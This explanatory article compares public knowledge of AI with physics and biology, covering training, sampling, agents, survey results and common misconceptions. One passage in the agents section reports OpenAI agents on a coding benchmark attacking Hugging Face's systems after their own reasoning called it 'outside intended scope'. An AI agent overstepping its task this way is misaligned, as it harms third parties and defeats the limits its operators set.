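# Public understanding of AI compared with physics and biology

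## What are the basic concepts of AI?

Public understanding of artificial intelligence (AI) is what people outside the field know or believe about how AI systems are made, what they can do and how they might cause harm. Most adults learned some physics and biology at school, but few had a lesson on AI. Today's systems also work quite differently from those in older textbooks and films.

The worry that people overrate their understanding of AI is older than chatbots. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, opened the book chapter *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008) by saying that the greatest danger of AI is that "people conclude too early that they understand it". Yudkowsky quoted the biologist Jacques Monod, who had written of the theory of evolution that "everybody thinks he understands it". A draft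 of the chapter (Yudkowsky, 2006) also compared AI with astronomy. Making a star out of hydrogen is hard too, but astronomers aren't known for promising stars and failing to deliver them. AI researchers did have a reputation for broken promises, and Yudkowsky reasoned that the difficulty of the work could not fully explain it. People must also find it unusually easy to think they know more about AI than they do.

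Yudkowsky made a similar mistake. Some early researchers hoped that a neural network trained by backpropagation (a way of tracing an error back through the network to its source) would turn out intelligent, and Yudkowsky's draft likens this hope to alchemy. Today's leading AI systems all rest on neural networks trained this way. But he was criticizing a hope with no mechanism behind it. A few lines later, he also imagined AI arriving through researchers accumulating working algorithms without deeply understanding the combined system, which is close to what happened.

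In a reply to Yudkowsky's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012), a later version of the text, the philosopher Colin Allen called the warnings sound but about as useful as the advice to buy low and sell high. He wrote that judging the risks requires "some knowledge of the current engineering pathways". Those pathways have since settled enough to describe briefly.

### From text to a trained model

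In ordinary software, a programmer writes down what the program should do. Developers of modern AI instead supply examples, and an algorithm finds numbers that fit them, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment for policymakers by more than 100 independent experts. Each number, called a weight, sets the strength of a connection in a neural network, which consists of simple calculating units arranged in layers. A large model has billions of weights.

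Software cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a large language model uses its weights only to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard definition of these probabilities as numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. In an invented example with only four possible tokens, a half-trained model given the text "The Earth goes around the" might assign 0.60 to "Sun", 0.25 to "Moon", 0.10 to "world" and 0.05 to "clock".

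Training improves these guesses. *Large Language Models for Cyber Security* (2025) describes the basic step. The algorithm takes a passage from the training data, removes the last word, runs the rest through the model and measures how far the prediction was from the actual word. No human has to mark the answers, because the text already contains them. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. For "Sun" at 0.60, the error is 0.51; at 0.05, it would have been 3.00. The algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, so that next time "Sun" might get 0.67, with an error of 0.40. The cognitive scientist Sean Trott compares the weights to knobs, like the one that sets the temperature of a shower (Trott, in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*).

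Developers repeat the step across billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model uses the same weights to process every sentence, so in general nobody can identify a single weight that stores a fact about the Earth's orbit.

This first stage, pre-training, produces a base model, which continues the text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may add another question instead of answering, because that may be the most likely continuation on a web page. Developers therefore fine-tune the model to make it more helpful. They train it further on sample instructions with good responses, or they reward outputs that people prefer. For mathematics and code, where a computer can often check the answer, they reward correct outputs.

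Zhicheng Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University in Seoul, stresses that these later stages change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. Lin's *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) sets out a minimal working model of such systems, built on four distinctions, and attributes six common errors to people blurring those distinctions. They are between the training objective and the deployed system, between the learned distribution and a single sample, among three kinds of memory, and between competence and agency.

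### From a model to an answer

A list of probabilities is not an answer. Something has to pick a token, add it to the text and run the model again, once for every token of the reply. The developers of a product choose the rule for picking. The simplest rule always takes the likeliest token. A common alternative draws at random, with a setting called temperature that sharpens or flattens the odds: the software raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In the invented example this gives:

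| Next token | Learned distribution | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Moon | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| world | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| clock | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

At temperature 2, more than a quarter of the product's answers would state that the Earth orbits the Moon. At 0.5, about one in seven would, and under the simplest rule none would. The weights are identical in all three cases. This illustrates Lin's distinction between the learned distribution and a single sample, and it is why one screenshot of a silly or brilliant answer is weak evidence about a model. The bland "assistant voice" of many chatbots is also partly a product choice, which Lin attributes to low temperatures and to the long, cautious instructions that the company puts before the user's message.

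### From a model to a product

Those instructions belong to the deployed system, which is what people use. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and filters. Even explanatory texts confuse models with systems. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026), written to help policymakers, lists ChatGPT among the models.

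The slip does little harm in conversation, but it matters when somebody asks how good "the AI" is. Lin cites a randomised trial from 2024 in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. In a follow-up with the same cases, the doctor and the AI first made separate assessments, and the AI then wrote a synthesis of both. Doctors working this way scored 82–85%, against 75% with conventional resources. Lin interprets this as a change in the workflow, not the model. A claim about what AI can do in medicine therefore means little unless it specifies how the AI is used. Knowing that the model was trained to predict the next token is not enough to tell whether such a claim is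 true.

Memory needs the same care, because the word covers three different things:

- Parametric memory is what training has left in the weights, a compressed and imperfect trace of the training data. If a chatbot knows the capital of France, this is usually where the knowledge sits. Ordinary use does not alter it.
- Contextual memory is the text in front of the model at the moment, including the conversation so far. An allergy that the user mentioned five messages ago is here, and drops out when the text grows too long.
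- External memory is whatever the product stores elsewhere, such as logs, documents or a user profile. Software copies pieces of it into the text when they seem relevant, so a chatbot can greet someone by name a month later with no change to its weights.

A company may also use stored conversations to train its next model, which moves information from external memory into the model's weights. Whether a chatbot "remembers me" therefore depends on that company's storage and training policies, and can't be determined from general facts about language models.

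An AI agent runs a model in a loop. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, the ordinary software around the model. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026) describes how the harness works in Codex, the company's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then produces tokens. If these form a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of a tool request.

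One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Each call makes the prompt longer, and a model can handle only a limited number of tokens at once, so the harness occasionally replaces the history with a shorter version. The model still predicts the next token at every step, but the harness now uses its output to edit files and run programs. So although it is true that the model "only predicts text", this is a poor guide to what the agent may do to a computer.

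Lin's distinction between competence and agency applies here, where people start to use words like "wants" and "decides". Competence is the reliable performance of a task. Agency, in the full sense, involves beliefs and intentions of the system's own. Lin would use words like "belief" and "desire" only for carefully specified functional roles. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be solving a coding benchmark attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes one agent's written reasoning, which described the attack as "outside intended scope" and then concluded that the agent should continue. Axios says the agents knew what they were doing. A description in Lin's manner would treat the break-in as equally real, but would say that the agent's text represented the limit and its next action crossed it.

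This distinction is less secure than the other three, which are engineering facts that anyone can check. Lin asserts that current systems have no unified beliefs, intentions or consciousness, but concedes in the conclusion that the framework does not settle whether they understand or possess agency. The concession seems better supported than the assertion. The distinction is still a useful reminder that a fluent first-person sentence is evidence that a system can produce such sentences, and that any claim about a mind behind it needs a separate argument.

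### "Grown, not built"

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, credits his co-founder Chris Olah with saying that AI systems are "grown more than they are built". A video game character speaks a line because somebody programmed it, but when a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chose one word over another or why it made a mistake. Amodei compares developing these systems to growing a plant. A gardener chooses the species, water, light and trellis, which roughly determine where the plant will grow but not its exact shape. Similarly, developers choose the network's general layout, the data and the training algorithm, but they do not directly design the mechanisms that form inside the network during training.

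The phrase can lead to exaggeration. *Unlocking AI understanding*, an information sheet from Anthropic, says that "nobody understands how large language models work", which is too blunt. Trott, who has used the metaphor but has mixed feelings about it, separates what is known from what is not. Developers know what they trained the model to do, how the training works, the value of every weight, and each arithmetic operation that turns an input into a prediction. But nobody has a good theory of which abilities will appear as by-products of learning to predict text, and nobody can generally say how particular weights produce a particular behaviour. Trott imagines engineers adjusting a machine of cogs and levers until it emits the right patterns of exhaust fumes, then finding to their surprise that it has learned to drive. They can inspect every cog and still not know which ones control the steering.

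OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the word "goblin" unintentionally became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers after the launch of GPT-5.1. An optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". Staff traced this to a training reward meant to encourage that personality's playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward scored answers with creature words higher than answers to the same problem without them. The habit also spread to answers outside the Nerdy setting, probably because rewarded outputs were included in later training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training when staff found the cause, so OpenAI added a written instruction to Codex to limit mentions of goblins, which changed the deployed system but not the model's weights.

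OpenAI shipped a trait that nobody had chosen through several versions, but it also found out why. Interpretability, the research field that looks for causes inside the network itself, has had similarly partial successes. In April 2025, Amodei described how Anthropic's researchers traced a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas through internal steps for "Dallas", "Texas" and "Austin". They also found more than 30 million such concepts in one mid-sized model, and suspect that even a small model may contain a billion or more. As late as September 2026, Axios reported that every leading laboratory had a team whose job was to work out what the company's own AI was doing.

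### Four things a person might know

"Understanding AI" could mean knowing facts about it, how it works, what it can do now, or the concepts needed to reason about risk. School science includes all four kinds of knowledge and, as with AI, a person can have one kind without the others.

A pupil can learn in one sentence that the Earth goes around the Sun, and that fact will still be true when the pupil retires. Comparable facts about AI are that developers train language models on huge amounts of text and that nobody writes the models' weights by hand.

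Understanding natural selection as a mechanism means seeing how variation, inheritance and unequal survival together change a population, not just being able to repeat "survival of the fittest". For AI, the mechanism is the cycle of predicting, measuring the error and adjusting the weights. Anyone who understands how selection produces an eye without a designer has already accepted a strange fact about AI, that a blind procedure can produce working machinery nobody designed. The comparison is limited because selection has no goal, while AI developers choose the objective and the data.

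School physics has no good equivalent to knowledge of AI's present capabilities, because the objects it studies do not gain new abilities. Medicine comes closer, since the infections an antibiotic can cure change as bacteria become resistant, but AI changes faster. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. According to Liu's chronology, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis sixteen months later. Mathematicians had sought a proof since 1859. AI's abilities are also uneven. It succeeds on very hard problems but fails on some basic ones, so a person cannot infer its other abilities from a single impressive or embarrassing example.

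A pupil who knows that unstable atoms emit radiation may still need the idea of dose to understand why a reactor accident is more dangerous than a chest X-ray. The corresponding ideas about AI risk are not technical. According to Allen's summary, *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* describes two of them: designers can choose the wrong target, or they can choose the right one and wrongly assume that a system that worked in tests will work elsewhere. The goblin reward was a harmless example of a wrong target. Another idea is what Yudkowsky named the "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy", the error of assuming that a powerful intelligence will do something merely because it could. People who predict paradise are as prone to this error as those who predict doom.

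Knowing one of the four well is a poor sign of knowing another. An engineer may be able to derive the training error but be a year out of date on what agents can do. Someone who works with an agent all day may know its abilities precisely and still think it looks up its answers in a database. In 2006, Yudkowsky had the vocabulary of risk but a low opinion of the method that later succeeded. Anyone comparing public understanding of AI with that of physics and biology therefore has to specify which of the four they are measuring. A quiz that covers both the Earth's orbit and the abilities of this year's chatbots compares a fact known for centuries with one that may have changed since the quiz was written.

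## How does public knowledge of AI compare with physics and biology?

In 2018, 72% of American adults correctly said that the Earth goes around the Sun. In 2025, 28% correctly said that a chatbot answers by predicting words. Part of this gap comes from differences between the questions. The astronomy question had two possible answers and the AI question had four, so random guessing would have been right half the time on the first and a quarter of the time on the second. The astronomy question also asked for a fact that schools teach, while the AI question asked how something works. The surveys contain enough detail for a rough estimate of how much of the gap comes from the questions.

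### What people know about science

The longest record comes from the United States, where the National Science Board's *Correct answers to individual factual knowledge questions* (2020) brings together surveys from 1985 to 2018, each of between 1,175 and 2,256 adults. Most of the questions are true-or-false statements, and "don't know" counts as a wrong answer. In 2018, 86% knew that the centre of the Earth is very hot and 79% that the continents move. But only 50% knew that antibiotics do not kill viruses, 46% that electrons are smaller than atoms and 44% that lasers do not work by focusing sound waves. Interviewers also asked people who knew that the Earth goes around the Sun how long one orbit takes. A quarter of them did not know, so 54% of all adults got both questions right.

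These numbers change little from decade to decade. The average score on a standard set of nine questions was 59% in 1992 and 62% in 2018, according to the National Science Board's *Correct answers to trend questions about basic scientific facts* (2020). Knowledge about antibiotics is an exception. The share of people who knew that antibiotics do not kill viruses rose from 25% in 1988 to 51% in 2001, and it has stayed near that level since.

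The American series of factual questions has more or less stopped. The National Science Board's *Science and Technology* (2022) keeps only the question on antibiotics, and the figures for it end in 2018. *Public Familiarity with Science and Technology Research Processes*, from NCSES, the federal statistics agency behind the series, describes a wider shift in research from testing facts to asking how well people understand the practice of science.

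Eurobarometer's *European citizens' knowledge and attitudes towards science and technology* (2025) reports interviews with 34,207 people in 35 countries, who judged ten statements true or false in September and October 2024. In the EU, 53% knew that antibiotics do not kill viruses and 45% knew that lasers do not focus sound waves. Both figures are within three percentage points of the American results from 2018. Only 42% knew that the world has fewer than ten billion people.

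The first eleven rows of the table below come from the National Science Board's *Percentage of correct answers to factual knowledge questions* (2018), and the last comes from Eurobarometer. A dash means the survey did not include the question.

| Percentage correct | Earth goes around the Sun | Electrons smaller than atoms | Lasers do not focus sound | Antibiotics do not kill viruses | Humans developed from earlier animals |
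|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (2016) | 73 | 48 | 45 | 51 | 52 |
| Canada (2013) | 87 | 58 | 53 | 53 | 74 |
| China (2015) | – | 22 | 19 | 24 | 68 |
| EU (2005) | 66 | 46 | 47 | 46 | 70 |
| India (2004) | 70 | 30 | – | 39 | 56 |
| Israel (2016) | 86 | 60 | 67 | 53 | 63 |
| Japan (2011) | – | 28 | 26 | 28 | 78 |
| Malaysia (2014) | 85 | 35 | 30 | 16 | – |
| Russia (2003) | – | 44 | 24 | 18 | 44 |
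| South Korea (2004) | 86 | 46 | 31 | 30 | 64 |
| Switzerland (2016) | – | 39 | – | 56 | – |
| EU (2024) | – | – | 45 | 53 | 67 |

The surveys are years apart and their wording varies (the Japanese question was about antibodies, not antibiotics), so small differences mean little. Still, no public in the table scores above 60% on electrons or 56% on antibiotics. These scores are too low to assume that ordinary adults have a firm grip on school physics and biology.

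Americans do about as well as people in other countries except on evolution, and that question may not measure knowledge. In a 2012 experiment reported by the National Science Board, the share who answered correctly rose from 48% to 72% when the statement began with "according to the theory of evolution". In another experiment, described in Science News Explores' *U.S. grasp of science is improving*, researchers asked one group about the evolution of elephants instead of humans. Three-quarters answered correctly, compared with half of those asked about humans. NCSE, an American group that defends the teaching of evolution, notes that the Board has left the question out of its measure of scientific literacy since 2010 because it may reflect personal belief. In 2018, 49% of Americans agreed that humans developed from earlier animals, but a figure above 70% is probably closer to the share who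 know what biology teaches.

### What people know about AI

Pew Research Center's *What Americans Know About AI, Cybersecurity and Big Tech* (2023) reports the results of a nine-question quiz on digital topics, including AI, that 5,101 American adults took in May 2023. Only 32% knew that large language models such as ChatGPT produce answers from word patterns they have learned from internet text. Another 53% said they were not sure, and the remaining 15% gave a wrong answer or none. By comparison, 80% knew that Elon Musk was running Tesla and Twitter.

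The Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 adults in August 2025 and made the full dataset public. The education scholar Mishra (2026) reanalysed it in *How do people think AI works?*. When asked what an AI system is doing when it responds, 45% of respondents said it looks up the exact answer in a database, 28% said it guesses which words should come next based on patterns it has learned, 21% said it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% said a human in the background writes each answer.

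People did somewhat better on how AI learns to write. 39% correctly said that it read huge amounts of text, while 33% thought programmers wrote down rules and 23% thought people typed in answers to millions of questions. 86% knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text.

Regular users of AI were no better than the public as a whole at identifying how it answers questions. Mishra found that 27% of them chose word prediction and 44% chose the database, almost the same as the figures for everybody. 49% of users knew that "hallucination" means an AI system making things up, compared with 52% of non-users. Frequent users were more likely to know how AI learns, although that might be because people who are curious about AI both use it more and read more about it.

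Awareness of AI has risen quickly. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults in February, found that 48% had heard a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022. The share who had heard at least a little about chatbots rose from 72% to 87% in eighteen months. When Pew asked what technology first comes to mind when people think of AI, 29% named chatbots and only 8% named robots or science fiction. But there is no sign that understanding of how chatbots work has improved too. Between 2023 and 2025, the share who had heard a lot about AI rose from 33% to 47%, while the share who could say how a chatbot answers was 32% in Pew's survey and 28% in Searchlight's. The two surveys worded the question differently, so the lower figure isn't evidence of a decline.

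### Why the surveys are hard to compare

Pew has also tested science knowledge with multiple-choice questions, which are closer in form to the questions about AI. *A Look at What the Public Knows and Does Not Know* (Funk and Goo, 2015) reports a 12-question quiz from 2014. Pew ran an 11-question quiz in 2019, and *Survey question wording and topline* (Pew Research Center, 2019) lists the answer options. The next table compares these surveys with the others.

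| Source | Date and sample | Question | Possible answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Board | 2018; 1,175 US adults | Whether the Earth goes around the Sun or the reverse | Two; "don't know" counts as wrong | 72% right |
| National Science Board | 2018; 1,175 US adults | "Electrons are smaller than atoms" | True or false; "don't know" counts as wrong | 46% right |
| Funk and Goo | Aug–Sept 2014; 3,278 US adults | Which property of a sound wave determines loudness | Multiple choice, no "don't know" | 35% right; 33% frequency; 23% wavelength |
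| Pew Research Center | Jan 2019; 4,464 US adults | What oil, natural gas and coal are examples of | Four, plus "not sure" | 68% right; 17% not sure |
| Eurobarometer | Sept–Oct 2024; 34,207 people in 35 countries | "Antibiotics kill viruses as well as bacteria" | True, false or "don't know" | EU: 53% right; 39% wrong; 8% don't know |
| Pew Research Center | May 2023; 5,101 US adults | How large language models such as ChatGPT produce answers | Multiple choice, with "not sure" | 32% right; 53% not sure |
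| Mishra, on Searchlight's data | Aug 2025; 2,301 US adults | What AI is doing when it responds to a prompt | Four | 28% right; 45% database; 21% script; 6% human |

### How much of it is guessing?

Some people who pick the right answer are guessing, and Searchlight's figures put an upper limit on how many. If a share *g* of respondents guess, and their guesses are spread evenly over *n* answers, each answer gets *g*/*n* from guessers plus everyone who chose it for a reason. So *g*/*n* can be no larger than the share who chose the least popular answer.

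The least popular answer to Searchlight's question was the human in the background, which 6% chose. If all of them were guessing, and guesses were spread evenly, another 6% picked each of the other three answers by luck, so at most 24% were guessing. That leaves at least 22% who had a reason for choosing word prediction, 39% for the database and 15% for the script.

This assumes that people who guess are equally likely to choose any answer, which is a generous assumption. People who don't know how a chatbot works may still doubt that a person is typing each reply, and guess among the other three answers. In that case, up to 63% of respondents could have been guessing, three times the 21% who chose the script, and as few as 7% would have chosen word prediction for a reason. The database would still be 17 points ahead, at 24%, because this kind of guessing adds the same amount to both answers.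 The popularity of the database answer is therefore much more certain than any estimate of how many people know the right answer.

Guessing makes a bigger difference to true-or-false questions. Pew Research Center (2013) put the statement about electrons to Americans by telephone and invited them to admit it if they did not know. The result was 47% true, 27% false and 25% who didn't know or wouldn't say. If everyone who said "false" was guessing, then another 27% guessed "true" and were lucky, and only 20% actually knew. Here is the same calculation for several questions:

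| Question | Source | Chose the right answer | Knew it, if guessing was as common as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI does when it answers | Mishra | 28% | 22% |
| How AI learns to write | Mishra | 39% | 34% |
| What makes a sound loud | Funk and Goo | 35% | 26% |
| How light passes through a magnifying glass | Funk and Goo | 46% | 36% |
| Whether electrons are smaller than atoms | Pew Research Center | 47% | 20% |
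| Whether all radioactivity is man-made | Pew Research Center | 66% | 44% |
| Whether antibiotics kill viruses (EU) | Eurobarometer | 53% | 14% |
| Whether lasers focus sound waves (EU) | Eurobarometer | 45% | 9% |

The last column gives lower limits. The 14% for antibiotics is surely too low, because many of the 39% who got it wrong probably believe that antibiotics work on viruses and weren't guessing. The true figures lie between these limits and the shares of right answers, so the shares alone don't give a reliable ranking. The question about how AI answers comes last of the eight by share of right answers, but it ranks above electrons, antibiotics and lasers by the lower limits.

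Guessing affects the multiple-choice questions less, so they make the fairer comparison. On these, people know slightly less about AI than about physics. Between 22% and 28% know how AI answers, and between 34% and 39% know how it learns. For physics, the ranges are 26% to 35% on the loudness question and 36% to 46% on the magnifying glass question.

### What a "not sure" option does

Pew's 2023 survey could be read as showing that 15% of Americans have the wrong idea about language models, and Searchlight's as showing that 72% do. Much of the difference probably comes from Pew's "not sure" option. Searchlight's four answers add up to 100%, so people who would have told Pew they were not sure had to give one of those answers instead.

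Survey researchers disagree about whether to make it easier for people to say "don't know". In a comparison of its own science surveys, Pew Research Center cites one analysis in which doing so gave a more valid measure of knowledge, because fewer people were right by luck. But it also cites studies of political knowledge in which people who half knew an answer chose "don't know" when they could have got it right.

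Neither view quite fits what seems to have happened with AI. If the 53% who were unsure in Pew's survey had guessed evenly among four answers, about 13% more of the public would have been right, for a total of 45%. Searchlight found that 28% were right. The questions differed and were asked two years apart, but the simplest explanation is that unsure people do not guess at random, and many pick the database answer when they have to choose.

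Physics offers a parallel. Between 2021 and 2024, the share of EU citizens who told Eurobarometer they did not know whether lasers focus sound waves fell by 13 percentage points, while the share answering correctly rose by 3 and the share answering incorrectly rose by 10. Many countries changed how they conducted interviews between those years, which may explain why fewer people said "don't know", but not why the wrong answer gained more than the right one. A statement that combines "lasers", "focusing" and "waves" sounds plausible, as does the idea that an AI system looks up its answers.

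A survey without a "not sure" option mixes people who already believed that language models look up answers in a database with people who chose that answer only when they read the question. The difference matters to teachers and journalists because people who know they don't know are easier to inform than people who are confidently wrong. In 2023, most Americans who did not know how language models work said so when given the option.

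The closest comparison between science and AI comes from Pew's surveys of 2019 and 2023, which used the same panel and both offered "not sure" as an answer. In 2019, 17% were unsure about fossil fuels, an easy topic, and in 2023, 53% were unsure about language models. Only 32% answered the language model question correctly, a lower share than for any of the 11 science questions in 2019. *What Americans know about science* (2019), Pew's summary of the earlier survey, reports that the hardest of those questions was about antacids, and 39% knew that the active ingredients are bases.

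### Facts and mechanisms

Among Americans, 86% know that chatbots write and answer questions with text, and the same share know that the centre of the Earth is very hot. In both subjects, scores are lower on questions about how something works.

Funk and Goo found that 34% of Americans knew that water boils at a lower temperature in Denver, high in the mountains, than in Los Angeles, near sea level. Nearly everyone boils water and hears loud and quiet sounds, but most people do not know the physics involved. This makes it less surprising that regular chatbot users are no better than other people at explaining chatbots.

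These surveys don't measure how well people understand biology, because their questions about evolution and antibiotics test only knowledge of facts. They therefore can't show whether people understand evolution better than they understand how developers train a language model.

The right answer about AI is also less clear-cut than the right answer about electrons. Lin lists "next-token prediction" itself as one of the six misconceptions, and a chatbot with web search does look things up. A few well-informed people may have hesitated over Searchlight's options for that reason, but they are unlikely to account for much of the 45%.

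Knowledge of AI varies more with age than knowledge of most school science does. Pew Research Center found that 45% of adults under 30 knew how language models work, but only 15% of those aged 65 and over. The National Science Board's *Correct answers to individual factual knowledge questions, by respondent characteristic* (2020) shows that 48% of people aged 18 to 24 and 38% of those 65 and over correctly answered the question about electrons, with no real difference on lasers. Evolution is the exception, at 70% and 38%. Several generations have been taught about atoms at school, but people have mostly picked up what they know about AI as adults.

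The complaint that people understand physics and biology but not AI is usually about writers, legislators and executives, most of whom have degrees, so the results for graduates are more relevant. Graduates know school facts much better than they know AI. In 2018, the National Science Board found that 71% of Americans with a bachelor's degree and 88% of those with a graduate degree knew that antibiotics do not kill viruses. In 2023, 49% of college graduates knew how language models produce answers. But only 52% of people with a four-year degree and 62% of those with a postgraduate degree knew what makes a sound loud, and some of the people with four-year degrees were guessing, because they had no "not sure" option. Among educated people, the gap is therefore wide for facts learned at school but narrow, perhaps even absent, for how things work.

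## Which beliefs about how AI works are wrong?

Most of the wrong answers in these surveys describe something real. People who think a chatbot follows a script, for instance, are right about many older chatbots. Lin finds the same pattern in the slogans of better-informed people, which take a true statement about one part of a system and apply it to the whole. Both kinds of error matter because people act on them.

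### "It looks up the answer in a database"

The most popular wrong answer in the Searchlight survey is understandable, since a chatbot with web search does look things up. But a model's weights contain no searchable records. A database search comes back empty if there is no entry on a topic, whereas a language model always has another token to pick, because the probabilities it calculates for the next token always add up to 1.

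An invented example shows how this can lead to a false reference. Someone asks a chatbot without a search tool for the 1987 study that first measured how honeybees react to lightning, but no such study exists. The chatbot replies: "Schmidt, K. (1987). Effects of lightning on foraging in honeybees. Journal of Apicultural Research, 26, 142–149." The probabilities in the table are also invented.

| Part of the reply | Probability | What makes it likely |
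|---|---|---|
| Schmidt, K. | 0.04 | A common surname |
| (1987) | 0.98 | The question gives the year |
| Effects of lightning on foraging in honeybees | 0.10 | Titles often restate the topic |
| Journal of Apicultural Research | 0.50 | A real journal about bees |
| 26 | 0.60 | Other references to the journal from 1987 |
| 142–149 | 0.001 | Articles are often about this long |

An invented reference looks right because the training data contained many references and the model has learned their form. The reader can't see the model's probabilities, so the page numbers look as reliable as the year. Once the model has written an invented author's name, such as "Schmidt", it continues from that name just as it would from a real one.

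The six probabilities multiply to about one in 850,000. If the user asked again, the chatbot would almost certainly name a different study. For a famous paper, nearly every probability would be close to 1 and the reply would stay the same. Asking twice is therefore a quick way to check a reference, though a product that always picks the most likely token will repeat a false one word for word. Developers can also fine-tune a model so that "I don't know of such a study" becomes the more likely reply.

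In *Mata v. Avianca*, an American lawsuit against an airline, lawyers cited cases that an AI system had made up. Courts responded with orders about disclosure and certification. Lin points out that some of these orders regulate "AI use" in general instead of the actual danger of citing sources that don't exist.

Now suppose the chatbot has a search tool. The harness sends a query about bees and lightning to a search engine and adds the results to the prompt. If the results include a real study, the model can copy the details from the prompt, and the probability of each part of the reference rises close to 1. If they include nothing relevant, the model becomes more likely to reply that the search found no such study. The chatbot can still make errors, because the search may return a poor page or the model may cite a real study for a claim that the study does not support.

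Lin cites two measurements of how much this helps. On FreshQA, a test of factual questions, adding search results to the prompt improved GPT-4's accuracy by 32.6–49.0%, with no change to the model. In a test on scientific literature, PaperQA2, an agent that finds and reads whole papers, was right on 85.2% of the questions it chose to answer and wrong on about one in seven. Human experts with PhD-level training, full internet access and up to a week for each set of questions scored 73.8%.

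### "It follows a script" and "someone programmed it to say that"

Nobody writes or approves a modern chatbot's ordinary answers before the user reads them. Many older customer service bots, by contrast, matched keywords to prewritten replies. Modern products still contain some fixed text, such as the company's standing instructions and the stock refusals that a filter may substitute for a reply.

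A customer who assumes that a company approved every sentence its chatbot produces is wrong about how the chatbot works, though not necessarily about who is responsible. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline liable for false information from its chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be separately responsible. The company makes a costlier mistake if it expects a chatbot to keep to approved wording as a script would.

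The belief that programmers wrote the rules is partly true, since they write the training algorithm and the harness, but they don't write the resulting behaviour. When a calculator gets a sum wrong, a programmer can find the faulty line of code and correct it without touching the rest. A language model has no such line, so developers have to train it further, which may change other things too, or add an instruction and hope the model follows it, as OpenAI did about the goblins.

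Educated people make this mistake too. The academic publisher SAGE's *Assistive and Generative AI Guidelines for Authors* warns of "inherent bias in AI tools because of human programming". The same sentence correctly mentions biased training text, and a generous reader could take "programming" to include the choice of data and rewards. Taken literally, though, the phrase suggests that a company could get an unbiased model by hiring fair-minded programmers, when those programmers would still have to train it on text full of other people's biases.

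### "Just autocomplete"

A language model predicts the next token at every step, much as autocomplete does on a phone. In APS Observer's *AI Revolution or Revulsion?*, Arturo Hernandez, editor of the journal *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, describes the latest AI as autocompletion taken one step further. This is a fair description of the mechanism, but people go wrong when they infer from it what a system cannot do.

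One problem with the inference is that predicting text well can require more than remembering common phrases. To complete "347 × 29 =" reliably, a model needs some way to calculate 10,063, because most multiplications of that size will be rare or missing in its training data. Fine-tuning then changes what the model predicts. A phone's autocomplete guesses what its owner would write next, whereas a model that developers have rewarded for correct answers assigns higher probability to text that earns the reward, whether or not a person would have written it.

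Tools widen the gap further. Lin's example is GeneGPT, which lets a language model query the databases of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information. It scored 0.83 on a genetics test, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The comparison includes several models, so the tools may not account for the whole difference. Still, a laboratory that tried only a chatbot without tools would have badly underestimated what it could build.

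"Stochastic parrots", a more scholarly version of the slogan, comes from a 2021 paper. The paper claimed that models stitch words together without reference to meaning, but as Lin recounts, it also criticised the size of the models, the origins of their training data and the harms of machine-written text. Some people now use the phrase to mean that AI cannot do much, and they may overlook the dangers the paper described.

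### "The average of the internet"

Chatbot prose is often bland, and people who read a lot notice it. One respondent in *Quotes from a Survey on Creativity, Writing, and Reading*, published in the biology journal ICB, called generative AI "a mediocrity generator". Lin cites an experiment that supports this complaint. Readers judged individual stories written with AI help to be more creative, but those stories were also more alike.

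The belief that a model has one average answer to give is wrong, because its probabilities depend on the words that came before. If half of the training data were English and half French, the model would continue English text in English and French text in French, rather than produce a gibberish average of the two. A request for a sonnet and a request for a lease also lead to very different probabilities, and the model can still produce unusual patterns if the prompt calls for them. Much of the blandness in models' answers comes from the settings and instructions that companies choose.

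A system can get further still by making many attempts if something selects the best ones. AlphaEvolve uses a language model to propose solutions and a program to score them. On 67 mathematical problems, it rediscovered the best known solution for most and improved on it for several. This works best where a computer can check the results. In art, a person has to choose. The film director Bennett Miller generated more than 100,000 images for an exhibition and showed about 20. Lin also cites a study of over 4 million artworks, which found that when artists used AI, the average novelty of their work fell but the peak novelty of its content rose.

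Someone who believes that bland AI writing is mathematically inevitable has no reason to try another prompt or ask for twenty drafts instead of one. That belief is wrong, but the critics may still be right about the overall effect on writing. If most people accept the first answer at the default settings, their texts will probably grow more alike.

### "It only memorises"

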